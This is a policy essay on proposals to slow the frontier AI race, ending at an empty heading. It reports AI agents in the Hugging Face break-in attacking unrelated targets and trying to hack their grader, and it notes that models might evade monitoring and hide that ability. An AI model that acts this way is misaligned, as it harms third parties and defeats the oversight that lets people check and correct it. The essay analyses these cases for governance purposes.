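Insurers have long records of fires and car crashes, but none of AI catastrophes. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole industry might be unable to cover one. Insurers may not be charging for ordinary AI risks either. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all kinds of AI accident seen so far. If insurers set the premiums for those policies without considering AI, companies pay the same whether or not they are careful with it.

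Of these measures, liability is the closest to existing law. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that many frontier companies may already be open to claims of negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Courts may treat voluntary safety standards as evidence of what is reasonable, especially when companies have publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks. This could help maintain standards, but if all the leading companies relaxed their policies together, a court might see the lower standard as normal. CNAS therefore wants legislators to settle in advance what counts as reasonable care.

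The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes its producer pay for injuries caused by defects, even if nobody proves the producer was careless. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It doesn't require AI developers to insure against a catastrophe.

A single country can impose liability or insurance requirements on any company, domestic or foreign, that has customers or assets there, which makes both measures harder to escape than a tax on data centres. But they have little effect on a developer with no assets in the country to seize, such as a foreign company that gives its models away. They also have little effect on the military race, because governments are difficult to sue.

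### Sharing the winner's prize

A windfall clause is a company's promise, made before anyone has won the AI race, to give away a large share of its profits from AI if they become extremely large. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI. Bova, Müller and Harack show in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that it could also make the race safer.

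They add the clause to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which companies give up safety to improve their chance of winning. Their main example has two companies, each of which considers the other's safe victory half as good as its own. If each also values a dollar given to good causes at 60 cents, and each will know the other's capabilities once the race begins, their formulas give the following results.

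| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Average payoff to each company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.578 |
| Half | 15% | 0.575 |
| All | 0% | 0.600 |

If the winner gives everything away, winning is worth no more than losing, so neither company has a reason to cut corners. Each loses 40 per cent of the value of the prize, but gains more than that because disaster is no longer possible and it no longer matters who wins. If the winner promises to give away only half, each company loses slightly more than it gains, because some of the danger remains. Companies might therefore accept a strict clause but refuse a moderate one.

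The clause becomes more attractive as the race gets more dangerous. With five companies, the chance of disaster without a clause rises to 45 per cent, and each would sign even if it valued a donated dollar at only 33 cents.

Companies might want to back out of the clause once they knew who was ahead, but Bova and colleagues find that most leaders would still rather keep it than have none. If a leader that would otherwise run a 50 per cent risk pledged 62.5 per cent of the prize, that would be enough to make it take full precautions, and its payoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. A leader so far ahead that it would take full precautions anyway would gain nothing from signing.

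In this version, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. An agreement among American companies alone would reduce the rivalry between them, but not their fear of a Chinese company that had not signed. The winner must also honor the clause, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. They also assume that companies can give the prize away, which is true of money but much less true of the power to dominate other countries.

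In the model, a company with nothing to gain from winning takes every precaution, so the risk falls to zero. That is probably too optimistic, even for companies. In Gan's model, removing the prize for speed still leaves a 12 per cent risk, partly because each company considers only its own share of the danger.

No law requires a windfall clause. OpenAI adopted something similar in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in a 2025 restructuring that gave the parent a stake of about 26 per cent. A company that makes a voluntary promise while it is small may abandon it once it needs a great deal of money.

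Public ownership would make sharing compulsory. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes Sanders's bill, which would put half the stock of the biggest companies into a sovereign wealth fund. A fund that owned half of every company would have no financial reason to prefer one winner over another, and its managers could vote for all of them to slow down if they wanted to and the shares carried votes. Otherwise the bill might change little, because it would halve both what the remaining shareholders gain from winning and what they lose if a catastrophe destroys the company. Shareholders who thought only of profit would race as before.

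Sharing the technology between countries could do more, in theory. In the first example of the RAND model, a country gains 2 by accelerating alone and loses 1 through the added danger, so it accelerates. If the winner had promised to share the technology, the country that came second could expect a payoff of 7 instead of 2. The gain from accelerating would then fall to 0.75, less than the loss, and both countries could hold back. But the loser would have to believe the promise, and the winner would have less reason to keep it after winning.

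### What governments can demand as customers

CNAS recommends that governments use their purchases to reward safe and secure AI. For example, a government could buy only models that independent experts have tested for dangerous capabilities. This changes a company's revenue rather than its costs, and a country can do it on its own.

A government's purchases are small compared with everyone else's, though, as the US defence awards show. Purchasing conditions would have more effect if large businesses copied them, or if companies found it easier to make a single product that met them than to make a separate version for the government.

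The American government already attaches conditions to its AI purchases, but these aren't meant to slow developers down. An executive order of July 2025 directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. The Pentagon favours suppliers that deliver new models quickly. Officials could reverse that incentive by asking for test results instead of speed, but they won't while they think moving too slowly is the greater risk.

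Governments have more leverage over AI companies when they control something the companies can't do without. CNAS suggests attaching basic safety and security conditions to the approval of AI infrastructure, such as data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further, proposing that only developers who submit to oversight should get the latest chips. A company can do without a defence contract, as Anthropic has shown, but it can't train a frontier model without chips. The United States could impose the oversight condition on its own companies and on most of the world, but this would have little effect on China, which already can't buy the best American chips.

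## Proposals for common limits on speed and for outside audits

Taxes and fines make going fast less profitable, but a company can still pay them and carry on. A common limit forbids going fast. In the first payoff table, if a limit binds both developers, neither can use speed to get ahead of the other. Each then gets 3 instead of 1, so both should want the limit even though neither would slow down alone.

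A workable limit has to specify what inspectors will measure, who the inspectors are, and how companies that break it will be penalized. The penalty must be larger if cheating is very profitable or often goes unnoticed.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wanted the US government to help develop tools for a slowdown. By the end of November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both proposed ways to limit the pace of development.

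### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In January 2026, Amodei still thought slowing AI was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026). By September he had changed his mind for two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors, known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

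He thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can, and he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That is a good reason not to have slowed down too early, but waiting can also make a slowdown harder to achieve. In the RAND model of two countries, restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI approaches, and players of Intelligence Rising mostly failed to reach a deal once one side was about to win.

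His plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team of outsiders, such as researchers from METR, the same kind of continuous access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals and has since begun working with such evaluators.

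Next, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, limited to what each side could verify. Amodei doesn't insist on this order.

Embedded evaluators matter because a company that can't see what its rivals are doing internally has little reason to believe their promises, though evaluators don't slow anyone down by themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can sustain a slower pace only if neither can race in secret for long, or if the danger is so great that each would slow down anyway.

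Altman and Musk backed the essay on the day it came out. Puel considered Anthropic's own commitments modest.

In November, Amodei outlined five principles for American legislation:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. Companies must test their models and submit to audits.
3. Frontier companies must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
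5. The frontier as a whole must advance at a measured pace.

The first three are about care, and the last two are about speed. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research looks like a voluntary version of the fourth, and its six-week delay looks like a small example of the fifth. Amodei still opposes a complete halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

The new Congress may be more receptive than the old one. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Republicans did little to regulate AI and that Democratic leaders, who take control in January 2027, want to act. The White House may still resist. A federal law could also weaken existing rules if it overrode state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a draft bill of Anthropic's, which leaked in the autumn, would override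 so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

### OpenAI's limit and how perplexity works

On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

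Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Lower perplexity means better predictions. The model reads part of a text and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, the same as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If that probability is always one tenth, its perplexity is 10. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is 0.69 for a perplexity of 2 and 2.30 for a perplexity of 10.

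Predicting text well can take real ability. Understanding a proof, for example, helps in predicting its last line. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict, and that other training methods mainly put that intelligence to use. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's scores as a first step towards a shared measure, although the scores show competitors where OpenAI stands.

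He expects new "transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on a first limit that none will cross until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his example of such a milestone, which is a successor to the current practice of reading the reasoning that a model writes as it works.

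The companies may not have long to agree. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken 11 months at the old rate, but would take about seven weeks at the new one, which has lasted less than a year.

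Perplexity is also a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models were better than humans at predicting the next token, although those models were much worse at most work. Companies would therefore need other tests to decide which perplexity score corresponds to a dangerous level of ability.

Inspectors would also need to compare scores fairly. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes their score per token look better. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56. A rule against losses below 0.70 per token would stop only the second model's developer. Inspectors could avoid this by testing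 every model on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing the losses of his company's models and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

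The first is that it measures only pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems or completing tasks and can make it much more capable without changing the loss. The table combines Kaplan's examples from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). All four models are OpenAI's, and the scores come from a combined measure of capability that Anthropic uses.

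| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to something that sometimes occurs. A subtler trick would be to make a model with a loss of 0.69 give the correct token a one-in-a-million probability once in every hundred tokens. This would raise its loss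 to 0.82, hiding about ten months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate.

He also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

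These objections apply to using loss alone, but Pachocki wrote of "perplexity and other measurements" and acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure, and a model that can evade monitoring might also be able to hide that ability.

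Larsen and colleagues, who want a much longer slowdown than either company, think a limit on perplexity would help even in its current form. They expect auditors to notice the crudest tricks, and think companies could improve the rule over time. But they also think reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then find ways to make AI even more capable without breaking the limit.

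Their other main worry is that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force. A company could save these methods and use them all at once when the limit moved, or a spy could steal them and use them immediately. They would therefore also limit research on new methods. That would make the slowdown last longer, but inspectors would have to judge which ideas a company's scientists may pursue, which is far more intrusive than checking a score.

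OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Until companies settle those points, the proposal gives them little protection from a rival that ignores the limit.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only AI far more capable than people.

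The signatories accepted four layers of oversight for frontier models: internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and supervision by the board, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. On 3 December, the White House said the companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply.

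The Accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no fine, and companies can still develop AI as fast as they like. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The administration has discussed turning the Accord into law, and courts deciding whether a company was negligent could treat its standards as evidence of reasonable care. Audits would also provide some of the inspectors needed to enforce a future speed limit. But in Gan's model, audits that improve safety work without limiting speed lead companies to race faster, which cancels part of the benefit.

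### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Amodei says that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The main American competition law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Rivals who agree to delay better products can easily look like a cartel, and a shared limit would also save AI companies a lot of money on training.

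Courts and regulators have dealt with similar agreements before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required.

Unlike those agreements, which held back a safer technology, a joint slowdown by AI companies would hold back a dangerous one. But a good motive may not make it legal. In 1978, American engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that the engineers couldn't defend their ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. An AI company that defended a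 joint slowdown by arguing that racing is dangerous would be making a similar claim.

Companies have several possible ways to adopt a common speed limit without violating antitrust law. They can jointly ask Congress for a limit and then obey it, because complying with a law isn't a conspiracy. Congress could also exempt safety agreements. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already protects some voluntary agreements that the government has approved and supervises, although nobody has tested it on a deal to slow AI. Each company could instead adopt the same limit independently, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea. That is legally safer, but any company could drop the limit at any time.

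### What inspectors can see, and whom they work for

A rule that applies only to released models lets a company use a more capable one internally, including to build its next model. A limit on training would cover internal models too, but only if somebody other than the company checks the score. This is the best argument for embedded evaluators, who could see a training run under way instead of learning about the model months later.

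Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave. But legal authority helps only if supervisors use it. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 although Federal Reserve supervisors had found many of its weaknesses, and the Fed's own review concluded that the supervisors hadn't pressed the bank hard enough to fix them.

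Auditors also tend to please whoever hires them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors sometimes check their work. These auditors reported far fewer dirty factories as clean, and the factories then polluted less. Under the Accord, companies hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. The six signatories could easily copy the central fund by all paying into one.

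Outside reviewers sometimes criticize the companies that give them access. In October 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. This is only one review, but people who read only the public report would have had a more favorable impression.

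### The charges of protecting incumbents and helping China

Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or seeking rules that suit itself. The charge is most plausible for audits. If evaluators and paperwork cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 per cent of its annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a start-up with $200 million in revenue would spend 25 per cent. Legislators could largely avoid this disparity by exempting companies far from the frontier.

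A fixed ceiling on capability has nearly the opposite effect. The leaders reach it first and have to wait, while smaller rivals catch up. A limit on each company's yearly progress would be much better for incumbents, because a company that started behind would stay behind. Anyone who suspects the big companies' motives could therefore check which kind of limit they support. Larsen and colleagues don't sell AI and want stricter limits than the companies do, which also counts against the charge.

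The same feature of a ceiling worries people who fear China. If American companies waited at a fixed limit for longer than their lead, Chinese companies that ignored it could catch up and then overtake them. Amodei proposes keeping tight controls on chip exports and slowing down by less than the lead. Parrack argues that the United States has so much more compute that it could speed up again if necessary. Neither answer helps much if China steals methods that American companies have found but agreed not to use, so a ceiling needs much better security than most proposals discuss.

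China isn't the only gap. Amazon and Microsoft have teams working on frontier models, and neither signed the Accord.

### More care or less speed

A proposal can make companies more careful without making it any less worthwhile to hurry.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who checks | Penalty | Effect on the gain from going faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly | Outsiders inside the company | Bad publicity, unless a law adds more | None alone, but they make a speed limit easier to enforce |
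| Amodei's speed limits | The pace of AI progress, especially when AI does the research | Embedded evaluators | Depends on the law | Smaller, if the limit binds every leading company |
| OpenAI's common limits | Loss and other measures of capability | Undecided | Undecided | Smaller at the limit, but not on the way to it |
| White House Accord | Nothing about speed | Internal teams and hired auditors | None | None |

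Only some testing requirements limit how fast a company can develop AI. A company that only has to publish its results can test carefully and still race. But if it can't train or use its next model until it passes, a strict test slows it down, and it gains less by rushing the work that the test examines.

Companies would still have some reason to race under a ceiling. The first company to reach it can still sell the best model for a few months, and the company that has saved up the most new methods will be ahead when the ceiling rises. Raising the ceiling in many small steps would shrink both rewards, because no company could get far ahead on any one step. But each step would require new measurements and a new decision about safeguards, and at OpenAI's recent pace those decisions might come every few weeks.

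## Proposals for agreements and deterrence between states

No one can fine the United States or China for breaking a limit on the pace of AI development, as Congress could fine an American company. An agreement between the two countries would last only if both preferred it to racing, each could detect cheating before the other gained a decisive lead, and each could then respond in a way that made the cheating pointless.

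The 2015 Iran nuclear deal illustrates why timing matters. Its limits kept Iran at least a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb, so that inspectors would have time to notice a breach and other governments time to act. If a secret AI project needed 12 months to gain a decisive lead, inspectors noticed it after five, and the other side needed four more to stop it or catch up, there would be three months to spare. If better training methods shortened the project to eight months, cheating would succeed even though detection and response took no longer than before.

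Good inspection isn't enough to secure an agreement if a government dislikes the terms. Inspectors were still confirming that Iran was complying with the nuclear deal when President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. According to one study reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other.

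The United States and China would probably disagree about how to limit AI. The United States is likely to prefer a freeze on both countries' compute, which would preserve its large lead in chips. China is likely to prefer that both countries stop at a fixed level of capability, because it could then catch up.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the agreements researchers and campaigners had proposed since 2023 and combined parts of them into a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Under this treaty, developers could keep building more powerful models unless auditors found them too dangerous. The United States and China would both have to join, and the rules would ideally cover military projects as well as companies.

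Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty covering models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. A network of the government AI safety institutes that test advanced models would set the threshold. Earlier proposals put it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

Above the threshold, the institutes would test a model periodically during training, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Private auditors would check how well the developer guards against theft and manages risk. Cloud companies would report their customers' identities and compute use, so that a developer couldn't easily cross the threshold unnoticed.

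If an institute decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the government concerned would have to pause its development. Scholefield and colleagues don't define "unacceptable", but they point to the American nuclear regulator's goal that a reactor should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model.

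They also leave it unclear what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. They write that the institutes should be convinced that a model is not unacceptably dangerous, but also that development should stop if the institutes determine that it is. Britain's institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe, so the treaty might stop almost every model above the threshold if developers had to prove safety, but hardly any if the institutes had to prove danger.

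The institutes also belong to the governments that are racing. Close testing exposes valuable secrets, so each institute might test only models built in its own country and ask the others to accept its results. American officials would then decide whether American development should stop. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could carry out inspections, but each government would still enforce the rules at home, and they propose no penalty for a government that refuses. They think trade and a share of AI's benefits are the most promising rewards for joining. These might attract smaller countries, but the United States or China might hope to gain much more by winning the race.

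### A ban on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty mentioned earlier, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations until countries knew how to proceed safely. That limit is about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have taken. People could keep using existing models. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, much as Larsen and colleagues would limit research on new training methods.

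A ban avoids arguments over test results, since inspectors only have to establish whether a training run was too large. But governments would have to give up far more than under the conditional treaty. The draft acknowledges that the political will for a ban doesn't exist yet.

An earlier proposal by Tolga Bilge, which Scholefield and colleagues describe, falls between the two. A joint international laboratory would build all models above 10²³ operations, and nobody would be allowed to build one above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory from their rules.

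A conditional treaty is easier to sign than a ban, but it works only if auditors recognise a dangerous model in time. A ban is safer if dangerous abilities can appear suddenly or if a model can hide them during tests.

### What inspectors could find out

Advanced chips are the easiest part of AI development to track because only a few companies make them. Governments can trace them through sales reports, customs records and payments. They can also find large data centres with satellites and infrared cameras, roughly estimate how heavily the centres are being used from their electricity use, and then send inspectors. Devices built into chips could report the chips' location or detect that someone has linked too many together, but these devices need more research, and governments might have to modify or replace chips already in use.

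How hard a project is for inspectors to find depends greatly on its size. The table gives rough training times on Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022. The figures are based on assumed values of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

| Chips | Electricity | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
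| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A 140-megawatt site is hard to hide, but a 1.4-megawatt site, which uses about as much electricity as 1,200 American homes, could fit inside an ordinary factory.

Better algorithms make small sites more dangerous. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year, which is close to some estimates of past progress. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²³, so 1,000 chips could train it in 11 days instead of nine and a half months. The institutes could lower the threshold to match, but inspectors would then have to search for much smaller sites, and many more harmless projects would come under the treaty.

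Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its owner is doing with it, because the same chips can train a new model or serve customers with an old one. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of its training time producing answers. Inspectors could find out by examining the software and the model, but those are the secrets a developer most wants to protect.

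Rival states have sometimes inspected each other without revealing all their secrets. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. This kind of inspection would be harder for AI because a trained model is a file, which could leave a site without guards seeing it, as a missile could not.

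Governments must also be willing to use the inspections they have negotiated. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a visit at short notice if they suspect a breach, but in the convention's first 25 years none did. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) call the science of verifying AI promises "nascent" and say it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

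### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states may be able to restrain one another without a treaty. Hendrycks also led the 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

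Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that builds superintelligence could dominate all others if it keeps control of the system, and would put every country at risk if it loses control. A rival therefore has a strong reason to stop the project, and they think it could do so fairly easily by secretly sabotaging a training run, launching a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bombing the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no state would dare to try for dominance, because it would expect such a response.

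This requires each state to know what its rivals are doing. Spies and satellites can find a huge data centre, but they may miss a breakthrough in methods, and a self-improving AI could become decisive before outsiders noticed. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend more openness about data centres, which would help but would take much of the same cooperation as a treaty. They list the surveillance of rival projects as a "wicked problem", one that technical fixes alone can't solve.

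It is also unclear how dangerous a project must look before another state attacks it. Suppose a government rates the harm from a rival's dominance at 100 and the harm from a war at 200. It thinks sabotage has a 70 per cent chance of stopping the rival's project and a 5 per cent chance of starting a war. If q is the chance that the project would otherwise bring dominance, sabotage prevents an expected harm of 70q and adds an expected harm of 10, so sabotage is worthwhile when q is above about 14 per cent. The rival doesn't know these figures, so it might provoke an attack by accident. It might also advance in small steps, none of which seems serious enough to justify a war.

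Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states should make clear in advance how they would escalate. They consider setting the thresholds for escalation another wicked problem. They also recommend that states build data centres far from cities to limit the harm from an attack.

If remote sites cut the chance of war in the example from 5 to 2 per cent, sabotage would be worthwhile whenever q was above about 6 per cent. This would make the threat of sabotage more believable, but it would also give governments more reason to attack on thin evidence.

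*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a nearly opposite kind of deterrence, which Baum and colleagues proposed in 2022. They suggested that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its AI infrastructure. If those threats worked, they would deter states from sabotaging rivals' projects, and MAIM would restrain no one because it relies on the threat of sabotage.

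The history of Iran's nuclear programme offers some support for both Hendrycks and his critics. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. The sabotage delayed the programme but did not deter Iran, which replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers. Yet they also write that several companies are trying to build superintelligence, and companies have continued to do so openly. Rival governments may not yet see those projects as bids for dominance, in which case nobody has tested whether the threat works.

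### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have agreed to much less. Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

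In November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel could help if, for example, escaped American agents attacked Chinese networks the way OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A quick warning might convince Chinese officials that the attack was an accident and help them stop it.

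A government that reports an accident reveals a weakness and invites blame. In 1986 the Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl disaster only after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the U.S.-China AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

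Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent saying that neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Compliance would be hard to check, and an officer who approved every suggestion a machine made within seconds would still count as involved.

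None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten its chip controls again, including on computing power that Chinese organisations rent abroad.

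### Why binding talks are stuck

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), argues that countries can't agree on how to govern AI because their interests conflict, which better summits won't change. The United States can regulate its AI companies at home, so it has no incentive to bind itself through an international agreement. China can't accept inspectors who would see its companies' confidential models and training methods. Both countries hope that AGI will give them an advantage no rival can match. Smaller countries worry about losing access to the best AI, and the United Nations can't overrule great powers.

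Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis could break the deadlock because Chernobyl led to new nuclear safety rules and the 2008 financial crisis led to stricter rules for banks. They warn that this doesn't always happen, citing the muddled international response to Covid-19. An AI crisis could also divide countries if one of them had caused it.

Smaller countries can make many of the preparations that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend without waiting for the United States or China. They could draft agreements in advance, decide which AI risks are unacceptable, give their safety institutes emergency powers, pay for tools that shut down a malfunctioning model, and build private links between diplomats and between technical experts.

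A group of such countries could also use access to its markets as leverage. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal in which an international body certifies countries that meet safety standards, and certified countries restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A group that included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would control much of the equipment and manufacturing on which American frontier AI depends. But all four rely on the United States for their security, so they would be reluctant to use that power against it.

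### A safer race instead of a slower one

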